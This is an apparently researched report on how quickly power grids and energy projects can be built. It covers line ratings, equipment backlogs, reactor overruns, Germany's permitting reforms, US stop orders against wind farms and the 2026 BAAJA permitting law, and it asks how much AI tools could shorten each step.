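The negative figure means the winter was warmer than the old limit assumed. Without the wind, the line might have been carrying more power than was safe. Even in summer, the dynamic limit was below the old one about 2–3% of the time, so better ratings can prevent overloads as well as add capacity.

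In Pennsylvania, dynamic ratings saved nearly $60 million in congestion costs on one of PPL Electric Utilities' lines and about $2 million on another. The equipment cost an estimated $1 million or less. Most lines would probably get worse results. Utilities put sensors where they expect the biggest gains, and Tsuchida wrote the paper for a clean-energy trade group, with data from companies that sell the technology.

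Raising a line's limit by 20% may not let the whole grid carry 20% more power, because another line may fill up next, and some lines are limited by voltage or stability instead of heat. Small increases can still be valuable. Oncor, a Texas utility, estimated that 5% more capacity would relieve up to 60% of congestion and that 10% would relieve most of it. But dynamic ratings won't replace many new lines, because planners also need power on hot, still evenings, when there is little wind to cool the wires.

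Power-flow control helps when one line is full while a parallel line still has room. This happens because electricity divides between the lines according to their resistance to the flow. Suppose two lines can each carry 500 MW, but 60% of the power takes the first one. That line is full when the total reaches 833 MW. A device that evens out the flow raises the total to 1,000 MW, a gain of 20% without a new line. Operators can sometimes get a similar result by switching particular lines off. Software is well suited to choosing which ones, because there are a huge number of combinations to check.

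Companies can also replace the wires and keep the towers. Modern wires with a light, strong core sag less when hot and can carry up to about twice as much power. The route usually stays the same, so companies deal with fewer landowners and permits, though crews must take the line out of service while they work. In October 2025 the federal government guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to rewire and rebuild nearly 5,000 miles of line in five states.

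Utilities have a reason to prefer expensive projects, because regulators generally let them earn a profit on what they invest. A $100 million rebuild is therefore worth far more to them than $1 million of sensors. AI can find the cheapest way to relieve a congested line, but the utility earns less by choosing it unless the regulator changes how utilities are paid.

### MISO's wait for hourly ratings

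FERC's Order 881, issued in 2021, requires grid operators to use power line ratings that change with the air temperature. MISO was due to start in July 2025, but in June 2025 FERC gave it until as late as 31 December 2028.

The rating is easy to calculate. Great River Energy already sends MISO a table that gives the limit for every five degrees of temperature. The hard part is the software that must feed hourly limits into MISO's power markets, for the present hour and for days ahead. In a statement published by FERC, one of its commissioners accepted that MISO's delays were "industry-wide and beyond its control", but urged MISO to introduce whatever parts it could sooner.

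PJM shows that grid operators can adopt the new hourly line ratings sooner. In March 2026 it became the first to adopt them fully, according to Electrical Contractor's *Looking Beyond Worst-Case Scenarios*. MISO could be almost three years behind. AI can probably write much of the missing code, but MISO depends on outside suppliers and has to test the code thoroughly, because a wrong limit could overload a line or distort prices across the region.

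MISO's independent market monitor estimated that the lack of temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings cost customers half a billion dollars between 2023 and 2024. If that covers two years and the cost stays the same, waiting from July 2025 to the end of 2028 would cost them nearly $900 million more. Customers don't set MISO's software schedule, and a grid operator would have a strong reason to hurry if it had to pay even a tenth of that cost itself.

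### What federal agencies did in 2026

FERC did more for existing lines than for new ones between regions. In February it declined to act on a study ordered by Congress that recommended another 35 GW of capacity between regions as insurance against extreme weather (Behr and Camacho, 2026, *FERC brushes off transmission study mandated by Congress*). In March it accepted SPP's plan, which sets fixed connection fees and is the first in any region to combine transmission planning with grid connection, according to FERC (2026).

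Order 1920 is moving slowly. In January FERC filed a brief defending the rule in a federal appeals court, according to Advanced Energy United's *The Transmission Possible Newsletter*. Every region has received extra time to comply, and Zimmerman and colleagues warn that many regions may not approve lines under the rule until well after 2030. With MISO's usual lead times, a line approved in 2031 would open between 2037 and 2041. But regions don't have to wait for the rule, and MISO has already started using similar methods.

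The Department of Energy moved in the same direction as FERC. In August it dropped three proposed national transmission corridors (*Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors*, 2026). Inside such a corridor, FERC can in some cases approve a line that a state has refused, so the decision removes a possible way around a state veto. The announcement also lists large loans for rebuilding existing lines, including about $3.3 billion for more than 2,800 miles of line in Texas, some of it new.

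In June, FERC told the regional grid operators it regulates that their rules may be unlawful if they don't properly consider dynamic ratings, power-flow control, better wires and similar technologies when a data center or other large user asks to connect. FERC commissioner Rosner (2026) then asked software developers for tools for studying these options accurately and explaining the results to the public. FERC has been considering a separate rule on dynamic ratings since 2022, but as of July it hadn't decided whether to require them.

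## How far can manufacturing, mining and construction be shortened?

Manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer and about five to deliver a large gas turbine. For most of that time, the order waits behind years of earlier orders, so bigger factories would help much more than faster paperwork. Better planning could help more with construction. Unfinished designs and faulty work that crews had to redo have delayed nuclear plants in particular by years. AI has done well on single tasks in factories and on building sites, but published results don't yet show that it makes a whole power plant open sooner.

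### How long buyers wait

| Item | Usual time from order to delivery |
|---|---|
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years on average, up to 4 |
| Transformer that connects a power plant to the grid | About 2.8 years |
| High-voltage cable | 2–3 years |
| Direct-current cable | Over 5 years |
| Switchgear (the grid's large switches and breakers) | About 10 months |
| Large gas turbine | Over 5 years |
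| Smaller gas turbine | 1.5–3 years |
| Ship for installing offshore wind turbines | About 3 years |
| Mine | About 16 years, from discovery to production |

The cable figures and the four-year upper limit for transformers come from an industry survey in the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). The averages for transformers and switchgear are mid-2025 figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, as reported in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Utility Dive's *5-year waits and rising costs* gives the turbine times. The ship figure is a rule of thumb, and the mine figure is an older IEA average for mines that opened between 2010 and 2019.

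Transformer waits don't seem to have improved much since then. Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada's Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (October 2026) still put the wait for large units at two to four years. Some American utilities order five years ahead, according to *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026).

A shipyard's experience also affects how quickly it can build. The *Charybdis*, the first American-built ship for installing offshore wind turbines, took almost five years from keel-laying to delivery in 2025.

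Buyers wait years for gas turbines because manufacturers have a long backlog of orders. In July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova had 116 GW of turbines on order or reserved. It expected to be making 20 GW a year by that summer, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will finish the 116 GW by about the start of 2031. This fits with Martucci's report in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) that it is now taking reservations for 2031. Using AI to design the rest of the power plant faster would not get these customers their turbines any sooner.

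Siemens Energy's customers are willing to pay a premium for faster delivery, according to S&P Global. Paying it shortens the delay for one project but makes other buyers wait longer. A developer who uses AI to find a free factory slot before its rivals also delays them, unless the slot would otherwise have gone empty. Only in that case does the world get more equipment that year.

The shortage of gas turbines both hurts and helps the climate. It delays gas plants that would replace some coal, but it also gives a company that can't get a turbine until 2031 a good reason to buy solar panels and batteries.

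### Why transformers are slow to make

Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and almost every power plant needs at least one. The largest are the size of a two-story house and weigh up to 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). US demand for the type that connects power plants to the grid nearly tripled between 2019 and 2025.

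A transformer's core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which wastes little energy as the current changes direction. Utility Dive reports that Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer. Imports face a 25% tariff, so Asian steelmakers also sell to Mexico and Canada, where manufacturers turn the steel into cores for American customers. Another American producer would have to master a difficult process for a small market.

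Workers then wind insulated copper wire into the transformer's coils, much of it by hand. *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid* (Behr, 2022) describes a factory in Roanoke, Virginia, where workers set spacers between the wires and tied sections together with nylon string. The coils have to be tight because a tree falling on a power line can create magnetic forces strong enough to shift them. New employees get a three-month introduction, and after that, a supervisor said, "it's still learn, learn, learn". The industry employed about 15,000 people at the time and would have needed three times as many to meet the government's goal of a zero-carbon grid by 2035.

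Utilities also order so many different designs that manufacturing is hard to automate. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from a council of executives that advises the US president, cites an estimate of more than 80,000 different distribution transformers, the smaller kind that serves streets and buildings. One manufacturer makes a pole-mounted model in 18 sizes and for 12 input voltages.

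Finally, manufacturers hesitate to expand. Those that added capacity during the 2004–2007 housing boom were badly hurt by the crash that followed. Cleveland-Cliffs announced a transformer factory in West Virginia in July 2024 and dropped the plan less than a year later.

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American transformer factories since 2023, Power Magazine reports, with large plants due to open in North Carolina in 2027 and Virginia in 2028. A new factory in Mississippi will double Hitachi's US production of small and medium-sized power transformers (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). Two of its larger models could serve a 200-megawatt solar farm. But in *Solving the Gridlock*, RMI expects shortages of grid equipment to last until at least 2030.

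Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, but that utilities don't ask because they buy only from suppliers on their approved lists. Tarver has a financial interest in saying this, and his estimate leaves out the time before the drawings are approved. Still, if he is even partly right, this is one of the few places where AI could shorten the wait directly. It could speed up the slow work of checking an unfamiliar factory's test records against a utility's standards. A utility that checked twenty more factories might find one with spare capacity.

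### Forecasts, standard designs and firm orders

Faster design alone wouldn't shorten the wait for transformers much. Suppose a factory has 300 orders and builds 100 transformers a year, and AI cuts the engineering for each one from six months to a week. Customers still wait three years, because engineers were already working on each order long before the workers who wind the coils needed the design. If standard designs let the same workers build 130 a year, the wait falls to about 2.3 years, provided the backlog doesn't grow.

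That second improvement is plausible. People get faster at a job they repeat, and machines can take over more of it. One large manufacturer told NIAC that standardization could raise output at its existing plants "by a significant factor". AI could work out which few hundred designs would cover most of what utilities need. But each utility would have to give up its own specifications, and some have older equipment that needs an unusual voltage.

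Better forecasts could sometimes persuade manufacturers to expand. Suppose a factory will earn its owner $100 million if demand lasts and lose $150 million if demand collapses. If the owner thinks the two are equally likely, the expected result is a loss of $25 million, so the owner doesn't build. If a better forecast raises the owner's estimate of the chance that demand will last to 70%, the expected result becomes a gain of $25 million. But the forecast might just as well show that demand will collapse, or that nobody can tell how many data centers will open.

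If utilities sign contracts that limit the loss to $25 million, the expected gain is $37.5 million, even with the original fifty-fifty forecast. The utilities take on the rest of the risk, and their customers will pay if the transformers aren't needed. According to NIAC, European utilities already commit to buying equipment five to ten years ahead and have reserved much of the manufacturing capacity that way. American utilities rarely do this, partly because they worry that state regulators will object.

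NIAC also suggests that the government act as a buyer of last resort, ordering transformers when factories have too little work and selling them when waits grow long. Electrifying Canada proposes that several countries pool their orders. Of the three remedies, probably only firm orders would help much with the special steel, because a mill needs some assurance of buyers for decades.

### Copper and mines

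Factories also need materials. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) models the US supply of transformers, inverters and similar equipment. It estimates how much equipment the country will need, including replacements for old units, and compares the metals required with the amounts likely to reach manufacturers. It projects that if electricity demand grows fast, supply will fall about 28.5% short of need by 2030. Copper would run short first, from 2027.

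The U.S. supply would fall short of demand by almost 15% for transformers and 30% for other equipment, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). A severe trade disruption would raise these shortfalls to about 25% and 36%. If demand grew modestly, there would be enough transformers, but the supply of other equipment would still be 16% short. Data centers could account for as much as two-thirds of the gap.

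The world probably has enough copper for this equipment, despite these numbers. The study's percentages imply a total need of roughly 950 gigavolt-amperes of equipment (a gigavolt-ampere is close to a gigawatt). Solar inverters, one of the more copper-intensive types, contain 370 tons per gigavolt-ampere. If all the equipment needed that much, the total would be about 350,000 tons, less than 2% of what the world's mines produce in a year. Equipment makers could probably get it by outbidding other buyers.

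Yao and Dvorkin use materials as a stand-in because manufacturers keep their factory data private, so the model can't show whether there will be enough winders. The model is better evidence that grid equipment could delay expansion than that copper in particular will.

In the longer run, electrification will need new mines. Companies took roughly 16 years to get from discovery to production, including about 12 for exploration and feasibility studies and only two or three for building the mine. AI could help choose where to drill, which is mostly a matter of interpreting data. But the 12 years also include the drilling itself, and often long periods when the metal's price was too low to justify the work.

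KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to decide where to drill, bought into a known copper deposit in Zambia in 2022. It hopes to start mining in the early 2030s. That is quick for the industry, but it is still around a decade, not counting the time others took to find the copper.

Reducing the need for new mines may save more time than opening them faster. Many battery makers have switched to lithium iron phosphate, which contains no nickel or cobalt. Aluminum can replace copper in many cables. Utilities can also fit sensors to get more out of their existing transformers, as they can with power lines, although Yao and Dvorkin find that this gives only partial relief.

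### Why solar farms rarely overrun and reactors often do

Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University collected data on 662 energy projects in 83 countries. On average, the projects cost 40% more to build than planned and took almost two years longer, according to Hurley's article about the study for the university. Cost overruns varied enormously, according to figures reported by Green Building Africa.

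| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 102.5% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 36.7% |
| Geothermal plants | 20.7% |
| Carbon capture | 14.9% |
| Bioenergy plants | 10.7% |
| Hydrogen plants | 6.4% |
| Wind farms | 5.2% |
| Solar farms and power lines | Often under budget |

Every figure in the table except the nuclear one is below the 40% average, so that average is a poor guide to a typical project. The study also covers only construction, so a power line like SunZia can count as a success by this measure even though construction began only after 17 years.

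Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, reaches much the same ranking with different data. *How big energy projects get done*, a summary of his book, places solar, wind and transmission among the best kinds of big project and nuclear among the worst. He puts the average overrun at about 1% for solar and 120% for nuclear.

His explanation is that a solar farm consists of one small thing repeated. A 200-megawatt farm has around 400,000 panels. If the crew mounts the first hundred badly, it learns and mounts the rest properly, and a broken panel doesn't stop the others. A nuclear plant has thousands of different parts, many of them buried in concrete or needed before the next part can go in. A crew that finds a steel plate in the wrong place may have to break up the concrete, get a new drawing approved and pour again while everyone else waits.

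Sovacool and Ryu found that the risk of cost overruns rises sharply for projects above 1,561 megawatts, though this may be partly because many of the very large projects are dams and reactors.

### What went wrong at Vogtle

| Reactor | Design | First concrete | In service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 (American) | March 2013 | July 2023 | 10.4 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 (American) | April 2009 | September 2018 | 9.4 |
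| Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates | APR1400 (Korean) | July 2012 | April 2021 | 8.7 |
| Zhangzhou 1, China | Hualong One (Chinese) | October 2019 | January 2025 | 5.2 |

At Vogtle, the builders started before Westinghouse had finished the detailed design. A factory in Louisiana delivered large prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and another contractor took over. Later, crews had to redo electrical work, and missing inspection records held up the first reactor for several more months. The two reactors cost more than twice the original estimate.

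Few Americans had built a reactor before, because the country had hardly started any since the 1970s. In a discussion published by Wood Mackenzie, one speaker draws similar lessons from Vogtle, saying that engineers, buyers and builders should work as a single team from the start, that training should begin earlier, and that better sequencing would avoid a lot of rework.

Sanmen, in China, has the same type of reactor as Vogtle, and its construction took only a year less even though China had plenty of experienced builders and a government that wanted the plant. Building a new and unfinished design seems to cause long delays in any country. Zhangzhou, also in China, took about four years less than Sanmen, with a more mature design and a workforce that had built many more reactors.

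The Korean company in charge of the Barakah nuclear plant had built similar reactors at home. The first unit was largely complete by 2018, but it couldn't run until the local operator got its license in 2020. The license took that long partly because the operator needed time to train its staff.

These cases suggest that a country building a new type of reactor could save four or five years if it finished the design first and had an experienced workforce. AI can help a lot with the design. It could check drawings against each other and work out the order for installing the parts. During construction, it could also flag missing inspection records the day they are due. It can't supply thousands of welders who have done the job before. Even a well-run project with a familiar design takes about five years, because crews still have to pour the concrete, install the equipment and test it.

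Faster approvals could make things worse if developers start building before they are ready. *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems* warns that hurrying could lead to less accurate estimates and more frequent delays, overruns and failed projects. If AI gets a reactor its permit two years sooner, the developer may do best to spend some of that time finishing the drawings before construction starts.

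### What has AI done in factories and on building sites?

Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products. In 2025 Westinghouse and Google tested AI that plans the work for building AP1000 reactors, but they haven't published a measured saving on a real site. Sellers of scheduling software often advertise big savings, but they usually compare the software's plan with the contractor's plan, which doesn't show whether construction took less time.

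*The AI we need for sustainable infrastructure*, an opinion piece in Eco-Business, argues that poor data gives AI little chance to learn why past projects ran late. Builders' experience sits in contracts, permits and PDFs that nobody shares. This is probably right, since each contractor has a reason not to share its mistakes.

Robots have produced more concrete results. The power company AES says its Maximo robot can install solar panels in half the usual time. If mounting panels takes five of the 15 months needed to build a solar farm, the robot would save at most two and a half months. The actual saving would be smaller because crews lay cable and build the substation during the same period. The bigger benefit may be that the same number of workers can build more farms each year.

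In 2025, a humanoid robot from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts onto a welding fixture at a BMW factory in South Carolina. It worked for about 1,250 hours, loading about 72 parts an hour. This was a single repetitive task in a building designed for robots. Winding a transformer that has to survive a lightning strike is much harder, and so is working on a muddy building site. But robots are improving fast, and this one didn't exist a few years earlier, so results from 2025 are a poor guide to what robots will do in 2030.

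In 2023, researchers at an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, using AI to choose the recipes. Other chemists examined the data and argued that none of the compounds was really new. A widely quoted study claimed that AI helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, but MIT, where the author had been a student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

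AI may still be good at finding materials, and newer models are far better at science than those of 2023. But even a perfect replacement for electrical steel would need a factory, years of testing and a utility willing to trust it in a transformer that has to last 40 years.

### Could AI multiply the physical economy?

The calculations so far assume roughly today's workers and machines. Some researchers, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, instead expect an "industrial explosion", in which AI greatly expands physical production.

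In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. A headset might show a worker new to building transformers exactly where to put each spacer and warn them before they make a mistake. Supporters estimate that this could double the average worker's output, because the best manual workers already produce about twice as much as the average. Better-run companies could triple output, and people who lose desk jobs could double the number of manual workers. These gains multiply to a factor of 12, which supporters round down to about 10.

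Then robots take over the physical work, including building more robots and factories. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they made only more buildings and equipment, they would double what they have in about two years. Supporters think AI could cut this to around a year, and that each later doubling would be faster as robots became cheaper to make. After five yearly doublings, there would be 32 times as many machines.

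History offers some evidence that physical production can grow very quickly when somebody is sure to buy the product. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, without AI. The world installed roughly 110 GW of solar panels in 2019 and more than 600 GW in 2025, doubling installations about every two and a half years.

But each step of the argument has problems. Good companies often have better machines, locations and suppliers as well as better managers, and AI can't simply provide those to their rivals. A laid-off accountant can't replace an electrician in a month, even with AI guidance through a headset. If AI closed only a third of each gap, output would rise about threefold instead of tenfold.

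The two-year doubling time is also too optimistic, because some factories, such as bakeries and drug plants, can't make robots. Factories also depend on mines, power plants and railways, which the $5.4 trillion leaves out and which would have to double too. As Amdahl's law would suggest, the slowest essential part limits how fast the whole system can grow. If the country doubled its transformer factories but not its supply of electrical steel, many of those factories would sit idle. Supporters reply that very capable AI would find substitutes or build new steel mills quickly. They may eventually be right, but the first new mill would still take just as long to build.

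Doubling annual additions of renewable capacity by 2030 would be enough to meet the COP28 goal, so decarbonization needs far less than explosive growth. Even the threefold gain from AI-directed workers would be more than enough if it came in time and reached every part of the supply chain.

A transformer factory takes about three years to plan and build, so one approved in 2027 will barely affect supplies by 2030. Buyers would also compete for the extra equipment. Yury Dvorkin told Fortune that transformers will go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium", and in an industrial explosion the highest bidders would probably be the companies building data centers and robot factories.

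## How much depends on national politics and law?

Germany permitted about five times as much onshore wind power in 2025 as in 2022, after parliament told officials to give renewables priority. Its turbines, permit offices and software changed much less over that period. In the United States, by contrast, the federal government has cut tax credits since 2025 and halted offshore wind farms that already had every permit they needed. Both policy changes had larger effects than AI tools have had so far. AI could help legislators write laws and find compromises, but it is less useful when an industry expects to lose from any compromise on offer.

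### German wind permits before and after 2022

An official deciding on a German wind farm has to weigh its electricity against other interests, such as a protected view, a historic church or a pair of nesting red kites. Before 2022 the law gave none of these priority, so the safest choice was often to refuse or to ask for another expert report. In July 2022 parliament declared renewable energy in the "overriding public interest" and gave it priority in these decisions until German electricity is almost free of emissions. An official who wants to refuse a wind farm now has to explain what makes the case exceptional. In 2023 a court in Greifswald applied the same reasoning to historic monuments.

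At about the same time, parliament also required the states to set aside 2% of the country's land for wind power by 2032, more than double the previous share. It replaced open-ended arguments about birds with a list of 15 species and standard distances. Until mid-2025, developers in designated wind areas could skip the project's own environmental impact assessment.

| Year | Onshore wind permitted (rounded) | Onshore wind built |
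|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 GW | 1.9 GW |
| 2022 | 4 GW | 2.4 GW |
| 2023 | 8 GW | 3.6 GW |
| 2024 | 14 GW | 3.3 GW |
| 2025 | 21 GW | 5.2 GW |

The offices approved five times as much capacity, but the average application still took roughly 18 months in 2025, compared with about two years before the reforms. The law seems to have worked mainly by turning likely refusals into approvals, which encouraged developers to apply in places they would once have avoided.

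Technology explains little of the jump, since officials kept most of their old planning tools and the turbines were larger but otherwise similar. The law probably caused most of the fivefold increase, but that figure overstates its lasting effect. The regulator also raised the maximum price in wind auctions by 25% for 2023, and many developers hurried to apply before the exemption from impact assessments ran out.

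Construction has only about doubled. After getting a permit, a developer still has to win an auction, order turbines, arrange a grid connection and get permission to move the blades along public roads. These steps usually take more than two years. Germany also gave up some protection for wildlife and landscapes. Residents have fewer grounds for stopping a turbine, and some developers can pay into a species fund instead of doing new bird surveys.

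### A gas terminal in 194 days

Germany moved much faster when it needed gas. Russia had supplied about half of Germany's gas, and after the invasion of Ukraine the German government wanted another source before winter. The country had no terminal for liquefied gas, which arrives by ship.

A German law that took effect in June 2022 listed possible sites for liquefied natural gas terminals and declared the terminals necessary. It let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals, gave the public a week instead of a month to inspect the plans, and sent lawsuits straight to the highest administrative court. Builders could start work before the final approval. At Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea, crews finished the jetty 194 days after driving the first pile, and the terminal opened that December.

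The engineering was ordinary, so most of the speed must have come from the law and the emergency behind it. But the project also had a head start, because an energy company had planned a terminal there before dropping the idea in 2020. The government chartered an existing ship rather than wait for a new one to be built. Agencies also put this project ahead of their other work, which they can't do for every project.

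Building the terminals quickly was expensive. The expected public cost of Germany's floating terminals rose from about €3 billion to nearly €10 billion during 2022. Environmental groups objected to the chlorine that the Wilhelmshaven ship released into the sea, a problem that a normal assessment would have examined first. The law also couldn't settle commercial disputes. A terminal at Stade, near Hamburg, came under the same rules but hadn't opened by the end of 2025, partly because of a dispute between the companies involved over the work.

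### What China's speed depends on

China normally uses something close to the German emergency procedure. State Grid, a state-owned company, built a 2,000-mile power line from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east between 2016 and the end of 2018. The SunZia line is about a quarter as long, and crews also took about three years to build it and its wind farm. China saved most of its time before construction began.

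In China, a national agency approves a long-distance power line as part of a long-term plan. State Grid designs it and can borrow cheaply from state-owned banks. The land belongs to the state or to village collectives, so a farmer may be able to bargain over compensation but can rarely stop the line in court. Beijing still can't get everything it wants by giving orders. Provinces at the receiving end sometimes resist a line because they would rather run their own power plants.

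Prices matter in China too. From June 2025, new solar farms had to sell their power at market prices instead of a more secure official price. Developers installed 93 GW of solar in May, the last month under the old rule, and 14 GW in June. The panels and crews were the same, so the new rule must explain nearly all of the drop, though much of it happened because developers rushed to finish projects before the rule changed.

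Central authority doesn't speed up everything. China's American-designed reactors at Sanmen took nine years to build, and its lead in solar also owes a great deal to its huge factories. Planners who face little opposition can make large mistakes. In 2016 China wasted about 17% of its potential wind power, mainly because it had built wind farms faster than the grid could use them. The same institutions also build coal plants quickly, and China started construction of more than 90 GW of coal power in 2024.

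### What Washington took back

In July 2025 Congress cut the main tax credits for wind and solar farms. A project now qualifies only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or the plant is running by the end of 2027. The credit was typically worth about $90 million for a $300 million solar farm. A long delay costs the developer of a farm that size about $40 million, so even a tool that prevented every delay couldn't replace the credit. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that the law would cut additions of clean power capacity by more than half through 2035. The cut also helped empty the grid connection queues.

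In July 2025, without a new law, the Interior Department ordered that dozens of routine decisions about wind and solar go to the secretary's office for approval. They included wildlife permits that some projects on private land need. AI could prepare a perfect file for each decision in minutes, but the decision would still have to wait for that office's approval.

President Trump stopped federal approvals for new wind farms on his first day in office. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the freeze in December 2025, almost 11 months later. The ruling required officials to consider applications again, but not to approve any.

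### How a fully permitted project can still be stopped

The government often has ways to take back a permit it has issued. Since 2025, federal officials have used several of them against wind power.

- They can order a pause. Offshore wind farms stand on seabed leased from the federal government, which keeps the power to suspend work.
- They can cancel an approval, as the Interior Department did in August 2025 with Lava Ridge, a large Idaho wind farm that the previous administration had approved eight months earlier.
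- When somebody sues over a permit, they can stop defending it and ask the judge to send it back for another look. In November 2025 a judge let them do this with SouthCoast Wind, off Massachusetts.
- They can withhold a small permission that the project still needs, such as a finding that its turbines won't endanger aircraft.

Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, was about 80% complete when the Interior Department ordered it to stop work in August 2025. A judge let work resume a month later. The developers said delays were costing the project about $2 million a day. In December the department paused all five large wind farms then under construction off the East Coast, citing national security. Judges had let all five resume by early February 2026.

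The developers won quickly by the standards of American courts, but each still lost three to six weeks. A stop order can also pressure a state government. The department halted Empire Wind, off New York, in April 2025 and let it resume a month later, after talks with the state's governor. Federal officials suggested that New York had become more willing to accept new gas pipelines. The governor denied making a deal on pipelines.

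### What the risk does to the price of power

Investors who fear a stop order demand a higher return. Suppose a wind farm costs $5 billion and repays its investors in equal yearly payments over 25 years. At a return of 8%, it pays them $468 million a year. At 10%, it pays $551 million, or about 18% more. Nearly all of a wind farm's cost comes at the start, so its electricity becomes almost 18% more expensive. The same rise in returns adds less to the cost of electricity from a gas plant, because much of that cost is fuel bought later.

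This example exaggerates the effect if the risk ends once the wind farm opens, because the owner can then refinance at a lower rate. But it also understates the effect by leaving out wind farms that nobody will finance at any price. The risk also affects projects that officials don't stop. A bank lending to a wind farm due to open in 2031 has to guess who will win the 2028 presidential election, and no forecast can make that loan safe.

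### What BAAJA changes

Democratic senators wanted a permitting law that would prevent a repeat. Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse broke off negotiations when the Interior Department paused the five wind farms, but later returned and negotiated the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) with two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026 and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Trump signed it on 3 December.

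BAAJA gives federal regulators more authority to approve large power lines and oversee utilities' planning (Geman 2026, *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*). The bill introduced in September let FERC permit a line that is in the public interest (DiGangi 2026, *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*). It also ended the right of existing utilities to build certain lines before anyone else could bid. The bill required grid planners to look for useful lines between regions, and it set a federal framework for dividing the cost (Lala 2026, *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*).

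These provisions deal with the obstacles that better analysis couldn't remove in the earlier two-state example. FERC could approve the $1 billion line even if West refused. But West would still lose $200 million, so it would have good reason to fight over the cost rules instead.

MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that the law tightens deadlines for environmental reviews and exempts projects with limited federal involvement. According to the Federation of American Scientists, if a review stays late for long enough, the law bars the head of the agency from traveling more than 25 miles from headquarters. Natural disasters and long government shutdowns count as excuses, but a shortage of staff doesn't. The penalty gives agencies a strong reason to use AI for drafting, and also a reason to approve a weak review on time.

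**Lawsuits.** Opponents generally have 150 days to sue, down from as much as six years. Joule Post adds that only people who commented on the project may sue, and that a court that finds a flaw in the review can only send it back for correction, not cancel the approval. By the earlier estimate, losing in court delays the average large project by 1.7 months, so the limit on courts can save at most that much on average. It may matter more to lenders, who worry about the rare project that loses its permit halfway through construction.

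The "permit certainty" provision in the Senate permitting bill would bar federal agencies from canceling or altering permits they have already issued, except in narrow circumstances. It covers every kind of energy because Democratic presidents have also stopped mines and pipelines, according to Heatmap's *What a President Can and Can't Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026). In *The New Rules of Permitting*, Waxman (2026) considers this the most important clause in the bill because it determines whose decisions last.

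A developer who faces an illegal stop order would still have to go to court, as the offshore wind developers did. The law should make that case easier to win, but it does much less for a wind farm still waiting for permits. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a guide to the bill by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes limits on agencies' power "backed by strong remedies". However, an official who dislikes wind farms can still ask for one more study before the deadline.

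### Who supported it, and who will carry it out

BAAJA had the support of fossil fuel companies, renewable energy groups and many unions, including the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation. The League of Conservation Voters and several other large environmental groups opposed it, as did the civil rights organization NAACP. Most House Democrats voted no, though 46 voted yes. Lawmakers reported that tribal nations feared losing meaningful consultation about projects that affect them.

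Much of the disagreement among Democrats was about which projects the permitting bill would help most. Josh Harder, a California representative, argued that clean energy would win if it could compete on equal terms, according to Heatmap's *The Big Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill Is Headed to Trump's Desk* (2026). Opponents expected many new fossil fuel projects. Both sides accepted that solar and wind need more power lines (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*). Three research groups found that the bill or its grid provisions would lower emissions.

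The *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), by the environmental law group Earthjustice, praises the grid provisions but objects that the bill would "cast permits in stone". The exceptions in the bill introduced in September didn't cover permits that an earlier administration had issued illegally. The objection is serious, because a clause that keeps a future president from stopping a wind farm also protects a badly reviewed mine. But a version that protected only clean energy probably could not have become law.

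The solar industry's trade association projects that the law will add about 167 GW of solar between 2028 and 2035, compared with continued permitting delays (Fischer 2026, *BAAJA Permit Reform*). That is about 21 GW a year, a lot for a country that added 49 GW of renewables of all kinds in 2025. The projection depends heavily on how much solar the model assumes the delays would hold back, and the association was campaigning for the bill.

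Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and FERC must write its own rules. The people in charge are the ones who stopped the wind farms. In *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, Portuondo (2026) expects a dispute over where the new investment goes, since Whitehouse wants more renewables and Trump doesn't. In *Permitting bill heads to Trump's desk as Democrats eye additional reforms*, DiGangi (2026) reported Harder's warning that the administration would pay "a very high price" for continuing its vendetta against solar and wind. The threat is credible because Harder's party is about to take control of Congress, but Congress can't issue permits.

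### Why it is easier to stop things than to start them

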